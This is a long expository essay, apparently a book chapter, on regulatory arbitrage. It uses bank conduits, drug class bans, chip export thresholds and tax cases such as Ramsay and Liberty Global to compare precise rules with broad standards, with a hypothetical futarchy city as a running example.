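Banks used another device to save far more capital, and it ended in heavy losses. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, studied conduits, which are companies that banks set up to buy assets such as mortgages. The assets typically lasted three to five years. A conduit paid for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within 30 days, and sold more when it fell due. The buyers were cautious investors, such as money market funds, who regarded the paper as safe because the bank guaranteed it. If they had taken on the risk of the mortgages instead, there would have been little reason to require capital from the bank.

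American regulators required a bank that gave investors a credit guarantee, which promised repayment whatever happened to the assets, to hold as much capital as if it had kept the assets itself. They required no capital for a liquidity guarantee, which promised repayment only if the assets were not in default. Banks then defined "default" by slow-moving measures such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. The commercial paper almost always fell due before the assets met that definition, so a liquidity guarantee covered nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee. By January 2007, liquidity guarantees backed 61% of the paper and credit guarantees 13%.

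After the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts in similar vehicles, collapsed, the board that sets American accounting standards moved in 2003 to put conduits back on banks' balance sheets. Banks found an exception that let them keep a conduit off the balance sheet if they sold its expected loss to someone else. The expected loss was tiny because the assets had rarely defaulted. By one estimate, the notes that banks sold to qualify came to about a tenth of one percent of conduit assets. The banks kept the risk of an unusually large loss. In July 2004, bank regulators also made the conduits' favorable capital treatment permanent, setting the requirement at a tenth of the normal one. The amount of paper outstanding, which had been flat for three years, grew from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007.

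On August 9, 2007, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Investors across the market stopped renewing their paper, and by December the total had fallen to $833 billion. The investors lost very little. Only 2.5% of the paper defaulted between July 2007 and December 2008, and everyone with a liquidity guarantee got their money back in full. The losses fell on the banks, which had to buy back the paper at face value. Acharya and colleagues estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming that the assets lost between 5% and 15% of their value.

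The banks' choice of guarantees suggests that they were trying to avoid the capital rule. Banks with less equity relative to their assets made more use of conduits with liquidity guarantees, but not of conduits with credit guarantees, which exposed them to almost the same risks without saving capital. If banks had simply wanted more mortgages, both kinds should have appealed to them. Almost all of the harm that capital rules exist to prevent therefore remained, and the funding may have made it worse, because frightened investors can easily stop renewing debt that falls due every month.

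### New molecules and slower chips

Drug laws have traditionally listed substances by name, and a chemist can get around them by altering a molecule while keeping its effect. By the end of 2024, the European Union's drugs agency was monitoring more than 1,000 new psychoactive substances. About 100 new ones appeared in Europe each year in 2014 and 2015, and 47 in 2024.

The United States tried a broader ban on variants of fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid. In February 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned the whole class, defined by specified changes to the structure of the fentanyl molecule. China, where much of the supply came from, adopted a class ban in May 2019. New fentanyl variants became much less common. But from 2019 onward, dealers began to sell nitazenes, strong opioids first developed in the 1950s. Nitazenes have a different structure, so the fentanyl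 ban did not cover them. The timing suggests that nitazenes replaced the banned variants, but doesn't prove it. American deaths involving synthetic opioids rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022, mostly because of fentanyl itself, which the law had controlled for decades. The class ban seems to have curbed the variants but made little difference to the number of deaths.

Nvidia redesigned its chips to stay below a US export threshold. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second. It then made a similar version of its newer H100, called the H800.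 The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 language model on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023, the department dropped the data-exchange condition and restricted chips by their processing power and by how densely they packed it. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scored 2,368, just under the relevant threshold of 2,400. That was about 15% of the H100's score, but the H20 could read its memory faster, which is useful for running a finished model. In April 2025, the government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell even this chip to China, but relented in July. In December 2025, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, in return for 25% of the revenue. The department began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026.

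A chip just below a threshold is not necessarily an evasion. If 2,400 is the most processing power that the government is willing to let China buy in a chip, one that scores 2,368 is within what the government meant to allow. The A800 is a clearer case of evasion, because slowing the connection between chips left each chip's processing power unchanged.

### What holds substitution back

In *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), the legal scholar Elizabeth Pollman asks why regulatory arbitrage isn't more common when there is so much to gain from it. She summarizes Fleischer's answer that it is limited by legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and by transaction costs, which are the costs of arranging a deal.

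The wine bonuses show the effect of transaction costs most clearly. Suppose national insurance would take 10% of a £100,000 bonus. If buying and reselling the wine costs 3%, the employer and employee save £7,000 between them. If it costs 12%, they are better off using cash and paying the national insurance, even though wine bonuses are still allowed. A ban can therefore work without covering every substitute, as long as the remaining substitutes cost more than they save.

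A scheme also needs professionals to design and defend it. McBarnet describes devices that came with supporting opinions from leading barristers, and a client would find it much harder to rely on a scheme that no respected lawyer would endorse. Lawyers, accountants and their clients have reputations to protect, but this restrains them less when everybody is doing the same thing. Household-name companies routinely used orphan subsidiaries, and a finance director in the 1980s could reasonably have seen nothing disreputable in them. Political constraints matter most to large companies that depend on official goodwill. Nvidia could design a chip to any threshold, but it could not stop the government from requiring a license for it.

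A policy market would keep only some of these restraints. Transaction costs would still count, because the expense of a roundabout policy would usually lower the forecast. But a proposer would not need a lawyer's opinion to submit a policy, and traders could bid up its price without putting their names to it.

The cases also differ in how good the substitute was and how soon it appeared.

| What the rule covered | Substitute | How close it was | How soon it appeared | How much of the harm survived |
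|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses in shares and other exchange-traded assets | Fine wine | Nearly as good as cash | Unknown | Nearly all, for those who used it |
| Companies with a majority owner or a controlled board | Orphan subsidiaries | Full control | In use by the 1980s | Nearly all |
| Companies under actual control | Deadlocked joint ventures | Shared control | After the 1989 act | Some |
| Credit lines of over a year | 364-day lines | Shorter, otherwise similar | Soon after Basel I took effect | Most |
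| Credit guarantees | Liquidity guarantees | Almost identical | Over several years | Nearly all |
| Fentanyl variants | Nitazenes | Similar effect, different structure | About a year | Unclear |
| Chips with high power and fast connections | A800 and H800 | Same power, slower connections | About a month for the A800 | Most |
| Chips with high or dense processing power | H20 | About 15% of the H100's power | Within months | Some |

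The judgments in the last column are rough, but they show a pattern. The substitute was nearly as good as the original when a rule described something incidental, such as the exchange on which an asset trades or the speed of a connection. People still found substitutes, but worse ones, when legislators wrote rules closer to what worried them, such as actual control or processing power. The city's council did not write rules closer to its concern, because each of its bans covered only one more method of making people leave.

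### Bans that worked

Fine wine and orphan subsidiaries are well known because they are ingenious, while bans that people obeyed get little attention, so the famous cases are poor evidence of how often bans fail. Murray (2026) complains in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage* that some people now use "regulatory arbitrage" for legal avoidance of every kind and period, and that this encourages a fatalistic belief that all regulation is futile.

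Spain and Portugal removed the capital advantage of conduits without banning them or trying to define a genuine liquidity guarantee. They required a bank to hold the same capital for assets in a conduit as for assets on its own balance sheet. Acharya and colleagues found that Spanish and Portuguese banks sponsored no conduits. This is what one would expect if banks set up conduits mainly to save capital, though two countries are a small sample and their banks may have differed in other ways.

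Partial success is probably more common than complete success or complete failure, and Aiyar (2014) measures a case of it. British regulators set a minimum capital requirement for each bank, and when they raised a bank's requirement, it lent less. Branches of foreign banks in Britain, which were outside these rules, responded by lending more, which offset about one-third of the reduction. If the city's ban on eviction had been offset at the same rate, the number of people who had to leave would have fallen from 10,000 to about 3,300, rather than to 9,000 as in the example. The British figure counts only lending by foreign branches, though, and companies that could not borrow from a regulated bank may also have turned to bond investors or non-bank lenders.

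## Do general standards hold up better than precise rules?

In the Companies Act 1989, Parliament added a catch-all test to its definition of a subsidiary, based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies still got around the new test, but less easily. The city could adopt a broad test too, replacing "no eviction by force" with "no policy may make residents' homes substantially less secure". A court could then reject the withdrawal of water, and probably the minimum flat size too, even if nobody had thought of either when the council wrote the test.

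### When a law gets its content

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or an official works out the content of a standard afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, because a court decides after the fact what was excessive on that road and in that weather. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate matter, since a rule can contain one threshold or two hundred, and a judge applying a standard can weigh one fact or many. People who complain that a rule covers the wrong cases may be objecting to its simplicity, and a more detailed rule might satisfy them.

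He mainly compares how much work rules and standards take. A rule takes more work to write because somebody has to study the subject first. A standard takes more work to apply because people must guess how a court would judge them, and the court must then study each case. For example, a rule might take 500 units of work to write and 1 per case to apply, while a standard might take 50 to write and 6 per case to apply.

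| Number of cases | Standard | Rule | Rule with evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 350 | 550 | 650 |
| 90 | 590 | 590 | 770 |
| 150 | 950 | 650 | 950 |
| 500 | 3,050 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The rule is cheaper above 90 cases. The last column adds 2 per case for the harm from people evading the rule, which raises the break-even point to 150 cases. If evasion costs 5 per case, the rule never becomes cheaper, because it then costs as much per case as the standard and more to write. People would also evade the standard. If that cost 1 per case, compared with 2 under the rule, the break-even point would fall to about 113.

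Policy proposals are few and unlike one another. A city that reviewed 30 a year would take three years to reach 90 cases and five to reach 150, and by then it would probably have had to rewrite the rule. So on these numbers, standards suit a policy market well. But Kaplow also points out that people are more likely to follow a law if they can easily find out what it requires, and sincere proposers would benefit from that.

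### Rare cases that become common

Drafters usually ignore rare cases because covering them would be more trouble than getting them wrong. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online guide to legal ideas, gives the example of two American judges, Holmes and Cardozo, who disagreed about railroad crossings. Holmes wanted a fixed rule that a driver must stop and look. Cardozo described situations in which that would be unwise. Holmes might reasonably have answered that these were exceptions, since nobody builds an awkward crossing to escape the rule.

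The legal scholar David Weisbach argued in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999) that taxpayers adapt to precise rules by switching to transactions that the drafters left out as too rare to matter. Levmore's reply, *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), describes the danger as the uncommon becoming common. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result for one deal in 1,000, at a cost of 20 units each time. The average cost is 0.02 units per deal, and no sensible drafter would spend time on it. But if advisers notice the error once the rule is published and a quarter of all deals take the same form, the average rises to 5 units, and the rule loses its advantage however many deals there are.

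Weisbach concludes that tax law is right to back up its precise rules with deliberately vague ones to counter abuse. Levmore suggests a different remedy, writing a precise rule and keeping part of it secret. The government might announce that investors will receive favorable tax treatment on assets they hold for a minimum period between three months and five years, then reveal the exact minimum after the tax year ends. Anyone who held an asset for five years would be sure to qualify, but nobody could design a deal to last just one day longer than the minimum. The government would also fix the period in advance, so it could not tailor the rule to the deals. Similarly, the city council could set a secret limit, somewhere between 50 and 1,000, on the number of residents a policy may displace, and reveal it once the year's proposals were in.

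Levmore suggests trying this as an experiment. He also allows that if secrecy didn't help, taxpayers' adaptations might be more an annoyance than a serious waste. That may be true of tax, because a treasury can make up the lost revenue from someone else, but a city has no comparable way to make up for 9,000 residents losing their homes in a rare case.

### Who gets the certainty?

The criminologist John Braithwaite accepts the usual defense of rules, that people can predict how they will apply, when the activity is simple and stable and doesn't involve large sums. But he argues in *Rules and Principles* (2002) that broad principles can be more certain when the activity is complex and changing and the stakes are large. Each rule that lawmakers add to close a gap has its own boundary and exceptions, so two competent advisers can understand every rule and still disagree about which one governs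 a new transaction.

Some of his evidence comes from nursing homes. American inspectors had hundreds of specific rules to enforce and Australian inspectors had 31 broad standards, yet the Australians were more consistent. The Americans had too many rules to check them all, and different inspectors checked different ones. This is good evidence that making each rule precise doesn't guarantee consistency across the whole body of law. It is weaker evidence about evasion, because a nursing home has much less to gain than a bank does from restructuring itself to fall outside a definition.

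Even a perfectly consistent rule can leave people uncertain about what they most want to know. A landlord drafting a proposal can see exactly what the ban on forced eviction allows, but a tenant learns little from it about whether she will still have a home next year, because it doesn't cover most of the ways she could lose one. A broader standard would make the law more certain for her and less certain for the landlord.

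In an experiment by Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis (2011), experienced financial officers decided how a company should report a lease. Those applying a less precise standard were less likely than those applying a precise one to treat the lease as an ordinary rental, an aggressive choice that would keep the debt off the company's balance sheet. This result counts against the worry that vague wording encourages people to take liberties by giving them more to argue about. A strong audit committee, the group of directors who oversee a company's accounts, restrained the officers who had the precise standard but made no difference to the others.

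One plausible explanation is that an officer who stays just below a threshold has a complete defense, while one who relies on a generous reading of a vague standard risks a regulator reading it differently. But the officers decided on paper, with no bank selling a scheme, no barrister supporting it, and no earlier rulings to study. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to a vague standard when it is new to them. British accounting is an example of what can happen over the following years.

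### Nine years to write and one use

After the orphan subsidiaries of the 1980s, British accounting regulators wanted a standard that companies could not evade by changing the legal form of a deal. The Accounting Standards Board's FRS 5 required companies to report the substance of their transactions. The standard took nine years and four drafts because critics kept objecting that it was too vague and impractical. They also demanded guidance, so the board provided detailed examples. According to McBarnet, some people then treated the examples as rules and as possible material for new schemes.

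McBarnet found that principles turned back into rules in several other ways. When British judges began to look at the substance of tax schemes in the 1980s, lawyers' and accountants' professional bodies negotiated limits with the tax authority on how it would use the new doctrine. Advisers also asked tax officials informally about "hypothetical" deals. The officials were reluctant to answer, but valued the questions because they revealed the latest schemes. If officials failed to challenge a practice, advisers could take that as approval and build on it. In Australia, a government review wanted guidance on the country's general anti-avoidance rule that would be clear but would not show avoiders which schemes were safe. McBarnet replies that this only restates the problem.

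The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began work in 1991, enforced the accounting standards. It could ask a court to make directors pay personally for correcting misleading accounts. Company law also required accounts to give "a true and fair view", and required directors to depart from any specific rule that prevented one. The panel announced that it would use this requirement against companies that complied only technically, but by 2001 it had never done so. Instead, it had questioned companies that departed from a specific rule to give a truer picture, and had tended to make them follow the rule. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company. No case had reached court, so no director had paid anything.

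The panel was cautious partly because other companies would copy the winning scheme if it lost in court. One regulator said that "a daft judge can kill a standard". A company that won might also demand compensation for the damage to its reputation, and the chairman himself called the panel's powers draconian. McBarnet adds that an untested power may deter people because nobody knows its limits, though the effect is likely to fade if the power is never used.

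The panel's inactivity could also mean that companies had started to comply. McBarnet doubts this, because people in the field could still point to many practices they considered borderline. Some companies, for example, followed the specific rules in the figures and put the true and fair version in the notes. Banks and analysts calculate debt ratios from the figures, so the notes did little to correct the impression. But McBarnet doesn't measure how much debt companies kept off their accounts before and after the reforms, so we can't tell how much avoidance fell, if at all. Her account is better evidence about enforcement, and it shows that people with wide powers to apply a standard may choose not to use them.

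### The rule-of-law objections

Lawyers and accountants who fought these reforms said that broad standards violate the rule of law, under which people should be able to know the law in advance and officials should have to obey it too. They complained that the standards were uncertain, applied retroactively and gave officials too much discretion.

The complaint about uncertainty is economic as well as moral. *Certainty and Discretion in New Zealand Regulation* compares a total lack of certainty to arbitrary power, and adds that businesses invest with more confidence when they can predict what officials will do. One reply, in *Does the Use of General Anti-Avoidance Rules to Combat Tax Avoidance Breach Principles of the Rule of Law?*, is that some unclarity is unavoidable because even the most specific rules have borderline cases. This is true, but a rule that only requires a banker to count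 364 days has very few. A better reply is that most people rarely come near the boundary of a standard such as "report the substance", and that many who do have gone there on purpose. As McBarnet points out, governments turned to broad standards because people were abusing precise rules.

Retroactivity is a harder problem. A court may decide in 2026 that a deal made in 2023 was abusive, when the taxpayer could not have looked up the answer before she signed. Officials can reduce the unfairness by ruling on deals in advance, or by applying a new interpretation only to later deals.

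Critics of discretion object to the power it gives officials. A UK government review lists the usual arguments on each side: broad goals leave room for experiment and adapt better to market changes, while rules constrain the regulator more effectively and make it easier to hold the regulator accountable for results. But rules leave discretion too. The American nursing home inspectors, for example, had to choose which of their hundreds of rules to check. Giving up broad standards also has drawbacks. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* describes anti-abuse provisions as notoriously difficult to apply but arguably essential to public trust in the fairness of the tax system, since people who lose that trust may stop paying voluntarily.

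Most concessions that would satisfy the critics also weaken the standard. Guidance, advance rulings and published reasons make it more predictable, but they also give people who want to avoid it precise terms to work around.

### Rules under a binding standard

Lawmakers can try to get some of the predictability of rules without giving them final authority. The theory in *Making tax law more certain* starts with overarching principles that bind taxpayers, including one against avoidance. It then adds perhaps a dozen sets of rules for the most common kinds of transaction. These rules are only examples of how the principles apply, and a principle overrides any rule that conflicts with it. Each set ends with an explanation that its rules are written to honor the principles.

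In the city, the binding text would be the sentence about secure homes, with forced eviction and cutting off water listed as examples of violations. A sponsor who wanted to remove the schools would have to argue that the policy leaves people's homes about as secure as before, even though the examples don't mention schools.

British company law already ranked the true and fair view above specific rules, and the panel enforced the rules anyway. *Making tax law more certain* anticipates that judges may do the same, and proposes building a shared understanding of the principles among judges, practitioners and the public. That would take years, and people who profit from a narrow reading would have little reason to help.

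Lawmakers can also combine a standard with a safe harbor, a precise description of conduct that is certain to be acceptable. In one of Levmore's examples from American tax law, a shareholder who sells shares back to the company is sure of favorable treatment if her stake falls by a large enough percentage. If it falls by less, she may still get that treatment, but she has to argue for it. The city could exempt any policy that would displace fewer than 50 people and make the sponsors of all others satisfy the court. If the council drew this safe harbor too narrowly, some harmless policies would need a hearing, whereas thousands of people lost their homes when it drew the eviction ban too narrowly. The safe harbor would still attract proposals that displace 49 people, so the council should set the limit at a level of harm it is prepared to accept.

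### Lists of permitted policies

Another option is to keep the precise wording but reverse the default, so that the city may adopt only policies on an approved list. If the drafters overlook a harmful option, it stays blocked. Some writers on AI safety recommend a similar arrangement for AI systems.

Instead of adding each new molecule to a list of banned drugs, Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 made it an offense to supply almost any substance for its psychoactive effect, apart from exempt ones such as alcohol, nicotine, caffeine and medicines. Suppliers could no longer get around the ban by altering a molecule, so they looked for gaps in the exemptions instead. In 2017, people accused of supplying nitrous oxide (laughing gas) argued that it was a medicine, and two prosecutions collapsed before the Court of Appeal rejected the argument.

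The same could happen in the city if the permitted list included "closing bus routes with fewer than 50 passengers a day". An official who wanted to isolate a poor district could run its buses only before dawn until few enough people used them, and then close the routes. The drafters would have far fewer items to check than there are possible policies, but they would still have to check each item for uses like this.

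A list of permitted policies also blocks good policies that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose someone designs a scheme of secure flats beside a training college that would raise poorer residents' incomes to $27,200 and mean income to $45,440, compared with a mean of $44,000 under ordinary training. If the list allows only ordinary training, the city gives up $144 million a year. The withdrawal of services cut total income by $135 million. If the list blocks one scheme like this for every withdrawal of services, the city is therefore slightly poorer than if it blocked neither, but 9,000 people keep their homes.

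Allowing only policies on an approved list makes more sense when mistakes are severe and new ideas are seldom valuable. Many countries require approval before a company may sell a new medicine because a bad one can kill people, and they accept that some patients will wait for a good one. An approved list is an awkward choice for futarchy, since much of the point of letting anyone propose a policy is to find ideas that officials have missed. Proposers would also have less reason to look for such ideas if the council had to amend the list before the markets could approve anything new.

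### When the standard binds a proposer of laws

Two of the rule-of-law objections are much weaker when a court applies the standard to each proposal before it becomes law. A proposer who guesses wrong loses a fee and some work, whereas a taxpayer who guesses wrong may have to hand over property. Retroactivity also largely disappears, because the court decides what the standard means after the policy is drafted but before anyone has lived under it. If the court must review every proposal, it cannot avoid hard cases the way the accounting panel did, although timid judges could still read the standard narrowly.

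The objection to discretion is stronger when it concerns who gets to decide. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, thinks people often overstate the case for rules based on certainty and predictability, and he concentrates on how rules allocate power. Gavison (1991), in *Legal Theory and the Role of Rules*, agrees that an important function of rules is to limit powers and settle who should decide what. A list of specific bans leaves nearly every decision to the markets, while a general ban on making homes "substantially less secure" would let judges veto budgets, building codes and bus timetables. Judges would also have to predict the effects of each policy, a job that futarchy was designed to give to speculators.

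The council might be able to keep this power for itself by amending the list quickly. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, argues that statutes can be strict because Parliament has democratic authority to change them when circumstances change. In the city, each amendment came only after a harmful policy had already won. The court could instead delay a suspicious proposal until the council had decided whether to ban it. Elected representatives would then decide what the list is meant to protect, and judges would only have to recognize a doubtful case. This would sometimes delay good policies too, and a council that wanted the poorer residents gone could decline to act.

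Proposers could also test a standard more cheaply than taxpayers can. Suppose the markets would approve any version of a harmful policy, and each version had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly allowed by the court. With 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Under Hanson's illustrative terms, a proposal costs $100,000 and pays $1 million if it passes, so each attempt would lose $50,000 on average. Only someone who expected to profit from the policy itself, such as a landlord, would keep trying. But the judges would explain each refusal, and a proposer who learned enough from their reasons to raise her chance above 10% could expect to make money from the reward alone.

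## How do courts look past the form of an arrangement to its substance?

A judge deciding whether a policy makes homes "substantially less secure" must work out what the policy does, whatever its sponsor calls it. Tax judges have dealt with a similar problem for about ninety years. Under the doctrine of substance over form, they judge an arrangement by what it does rather than by its legal description. They have never agreed on how far to take this, because taxpayers are also entitled to rely on the words of a statute.

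### Two answers in one year

Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held 1,000 shares in Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the shares and keep the money, but if her company had sold them and passed on the proceeds, she would have paid tax on a dividend. According to Freeman Law's *Gregory v. Helvering*, her company instead set up a new company, Averill, in September 1928 and transferred the shares to it three days later. Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. It dissolved within days and gave her the Monitor shares, which she sold. American law allowed companies to reorganize without immediate tax, and her plan followed the statute's description of a reorganization.

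In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court accepted that people may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. But Averill, the company created for Gregory's reorganization, had only received shares and passed them to her, and was never meant to do any other business. The Court concluded that Gregory had moved shares to herself, and that Congress had not intended the reorganization rules to cover such a transfer.

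The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took the opposite view a few months later, in a case reported in 1936. The Duke of Westminster could not deduct his servants' wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct annual payments he had committed to by deed. So he signed deeds promising his gardener and other staff regular sums for seven years, whether or not they kept working for him. A letter explained that they could still claim full wages on top, but that the Duke expected them to accept only enough to bring the total up to their usual pay. The tax authority argued that the payments were really wages. The Lords held by four to one that they were annual payments under the deeds, so the Duke could deduct them.

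The facts explain part of the difference. A gardener who left the Duke's service could have kept collecting his money, so the deeds had a real legal effect, while Averill existed only to pass shares along. Another part is that the Americans asked what Congress intended the rule to do, while most of the British judges asked only what legal effect the documents had.

### A loss that cost only a fee

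The Westminster case protected many British tax schemes for more than forty years. The House of Lords limited that protection in *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981). Ramsay, a farming company, had made a taxable gain of £187,977 and bought a ready-made scheme to produce a loss that would cancel it. Lord Wilberforce, who gave the leading speech, noted that customers of such schemes only had to state the size of their gain, and the promoter filled in the figures.

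Ramsay bought shares in a company and made it two loans, on terms reproduced in vLex's *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue*. Each loan was for £218,750 at 11% interest, and Ramsay could, once only, lower the rate on one and raise the rate on the other by the same amount. It lowered the first to zero and raised the second to 22%. The second loan became much more valuable, and the company's shares lost value because the company now had a much more expensive debt. Ramsay sold the loan at a profit, which it claimed was exempt from tax, and disposed of the shares at a loss, which it set against its original gain. A finance house provided the money and got it back at the end. Apart from paying the promoter's fee and expenses, Ramsay ended in the same financial position as it had started.

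Wilberforce accepted that a court could not ignore a genuine document, but he said it need not look at one "in blinkers" and could consider the steps of a single plan together. Taken as a whole, the plan had produced no loss of the kind the tax statute was concerned with.

Ramsay also lost on a narrower point. According to ACCA's *W.T. Ramsay V Cir*, the Lords held that the profit on the loan was taxable after all, so the scheme would have failed even without the broader reasoning. The broader reasoning mattered more beyond this case, because another promoter could have avoided the narrow point by using a different kind of asset.

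### What advisers took from the judgment

The judges had remarked that Ramsay's transactions were "all over by lunch" and had no business purpose. McBarnet found that advisers treated these remarks as instructions for designing the next scheme. They added a business purpose and recorded it with "careful minuting". They spread the steps over a longer period, with gaps between them, and built in contingencies so the outcome would not look certain.

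In *Craven v White* (1988), the House of Lords refused, by three to two, to apply Ramsay to taxpayers who had moved their shares into an offshore company before securing a buyer, because a sale was still uncertain. That uncertainty was real, so the decision did not endorse invented contingencies. In 2004, the Lords considered a scheme whose designers had priced its options to leave a small chance that the plan would not be completed. The Lords ignored this chance because it served no commercial purpose. In 2016, the UK Supreme Court, which had replaced the House of Lords as the highest court, likewise disregarded a condition that the bank UBS had attached to bonuses paid in shares. UBS had added the condition to qualify for a tax exemption, and under it employees would receive slightly less if the stock market rose past a set level in the next few weeks.

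British courts eventually ruled against schemes that used invented contingencies, but the first of these two rulings came 23 years after Ramsay. Tax officials had also been slow to test the doctrine. McBarnet reports that inspectors needed central permission to invoke Ramsay, because the tax authority did not want a court to set the doctrine's limits in a badly chosen case.

### From a doctrine to a way of reading statutes

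In *MacNiven v Westmoreland Investments Ltd* (2001), Lord Nicholls called the phrase "the Ramsay principle" potentially misleading. He said that the House of Lords had announced no new legal principle in 1981, and that a court should work out the legal nature of a transaction and then relate it to the language of the statute.

In Westmoreland, a company owed a pension fund a large amount of interest that it could not pay. The fund lent it the money, and the company used the loan to pay the interest, then claimed a deduction for interest "paid". The money had gone in a circle, as it had in Ramsay, but the taxpayer won because the statute gave a deduction for paying interest, and someone who pays a debt with borrowed money has still paid it. Later judges summed up this approach, called purposive interpretation, as reading the statute according to its purpose and looking at the facts realistically.

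The Ramsay approach partly answers the complaint that broad doctrines give officials too much discretion, since a judge has to connect her decision to something Parliament enacted. It has been less successful in making the law predictable. In 1979, before Ramsay, the House of Lords upheld a scheme based on annuities. In 1993, it applied Ramsay to a similar scheme and declined to follow its earlier decision. The Supreme Court was still divided over when and how Ramsay applies in a 2025 dispute involving Royal Bank of Canada. Addleshaw Goddard's *RBC from the island of literal interpretation to the continental shelf*, a law firm's note, concludes that the decision leaves the law unclear.

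### The American test and its penalties

American courts developed *Gregory* into the economic substance doctrine, but disagreed about what the doctrine required. Congress put it into section 7701(o) of the tax code in 2010. In *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, quotes a House committee's explanation that a system made only of rules could not prescribe the right result for every transaction people might devise.

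Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it meets both of these requirements:

1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effect on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from that effect.

Before 2010, some courts required both, some accepted either, and others weighed a range of factors. The statute also requires taxpayers who defend a transaction by its potential for profit to show that the profit they expect before tax is substantial compared with the tax they expect to save. A deal designed to save $1 million in tax would be hard to defend by saying that it might also earn $10,000.

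A taxpayer who fails the test loses the tax benefit and pays a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax. The New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Codification of the Economic Substance Doctrine* (2011) notes that the rate rises to 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the transaction, and that liability is strict. A respected lawyer's opinion is therefore no defense, although it often protects against other tax penalties.

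The US Tax Court's *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025) concerned an eye surgeon in Texas who set up two small insurance companies. His businesses could deduct the premiums they paid, and an insurer that collected no more than $1.2 million a year (later $2.2 million) could exclude those premiums from its taxable income. His assistant asked an adviser for "the max" the businesses could pay. Between 2013 and 2016, they paid his insurers more than $4.5 million, while buying commercial cover for many of the same risks for about $68,000 to $106,000 a year. The court upheld the penalties and applied a 40% rate for some of the years. The National Law Review's *Tax Court Confirms Codified Economic Substance Doctrine Requires Threshold Relevancy Determination* (2025) highlights another part of the ruling, which requires taxpayers to disclose when they file the return. Otherwise, they could wait to disclose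 until they were audited.

### The dispute over when the doctrine applies

The statute applies only to transactions to which the doctrine is "relevant", a word Congress did not define. The outcome of the Liberty Global case depended on how the court interpreted that word.

Liberty Global, Inc., an American telecommunications company with a British parent, found a mismatch in the 2017 tax law. The law generally taxed American owners on a foreign subsidiary's earnings each year, then let them deduct dividends paid from those earnings so that they weren't taxed twice. But only those who owned the subsidiary on the last day of its tax year owed the annual tax, and a company that sold the subsidiary earlier could still claim the deduction.

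The company's plan, called Project Soy, took four days in December 2018. In the first three steps, the company rearranged a Belgian subsidiary to create $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. It then sold the subsidiary to its own British parent for a gain of $2.4 billion. Because the subsidiary now had large earnings on paper, the gain counted as a dividend, and the company claimed a deduction for all of it. The subsidiary had no American owner on the last day of the year, so no one owed US tax on the paper earnings. The company sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

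The Treasury had tried to close the gap with a retroactive regulation, but the trial judge struck it down because the Treasury had issued it without asking for public comment. The scheme still failed under the general doctrine. Liberty Global admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose other than tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant.

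The Tenth Circuit disagreed by two to one. The majority held that the doctrine is relevant when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend. It also judged the four steps as one transaction, because otherwise advisers could protect any scheme by including a few ordinary steps.

Judge Allison Eid argued in dissent that a court must first decide, as a separate question, whether the doctrine is relevant, and only then apply the two requirements. In her view, the doctrine applies only where the tax provision itself depends on economic reality or motive, as when it refers to a "loss" or an "owner". Other provisions are designed to let people act for tax reasons. A clean energy credit, for example, is meant to persuade companies to make investments they would not otherwise make, so requiring a purpose apart from tax would be absurd. The majority has a good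 answer to this example, since Congress plainly intended the credit. Eid's stronger objection is that the majority's test gives the government "a blank check", because officials can say of any scheme they dislike that Congress never intended it.

In August 2026, the full Tenth Circuit voted nine to three against rehearing the case, according to its order in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026). In *Patel*, the Tax Court had already adopted a view closer to Eid's. It treated the doctrine's relevance as a separate question and answered it by looking at how courts had handled similar transactions before 2010. It still found the doctrine relevant to the surgeon's insurers, because courts had often applied it to insurance. Steptoe's *Tenth Circuit Endorses Broad Application of Economic Substance Doctrine* points out that the *Liberty Global* decision binds only courts within the Tenth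 Circuit and gives no clear method for deciding relevance.

Advisers have begun to draw practical lessons, as they did from Ramsay. Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) stresses the need to define a transaction's scope carefully. Another law firm's article is titled *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS 10th Circ. Win*. Recording a real purpose is legitimate, but a court will find it hard to tell a good record of a real purpose from a good record of an invented one.

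### Britain, Australia and Canada

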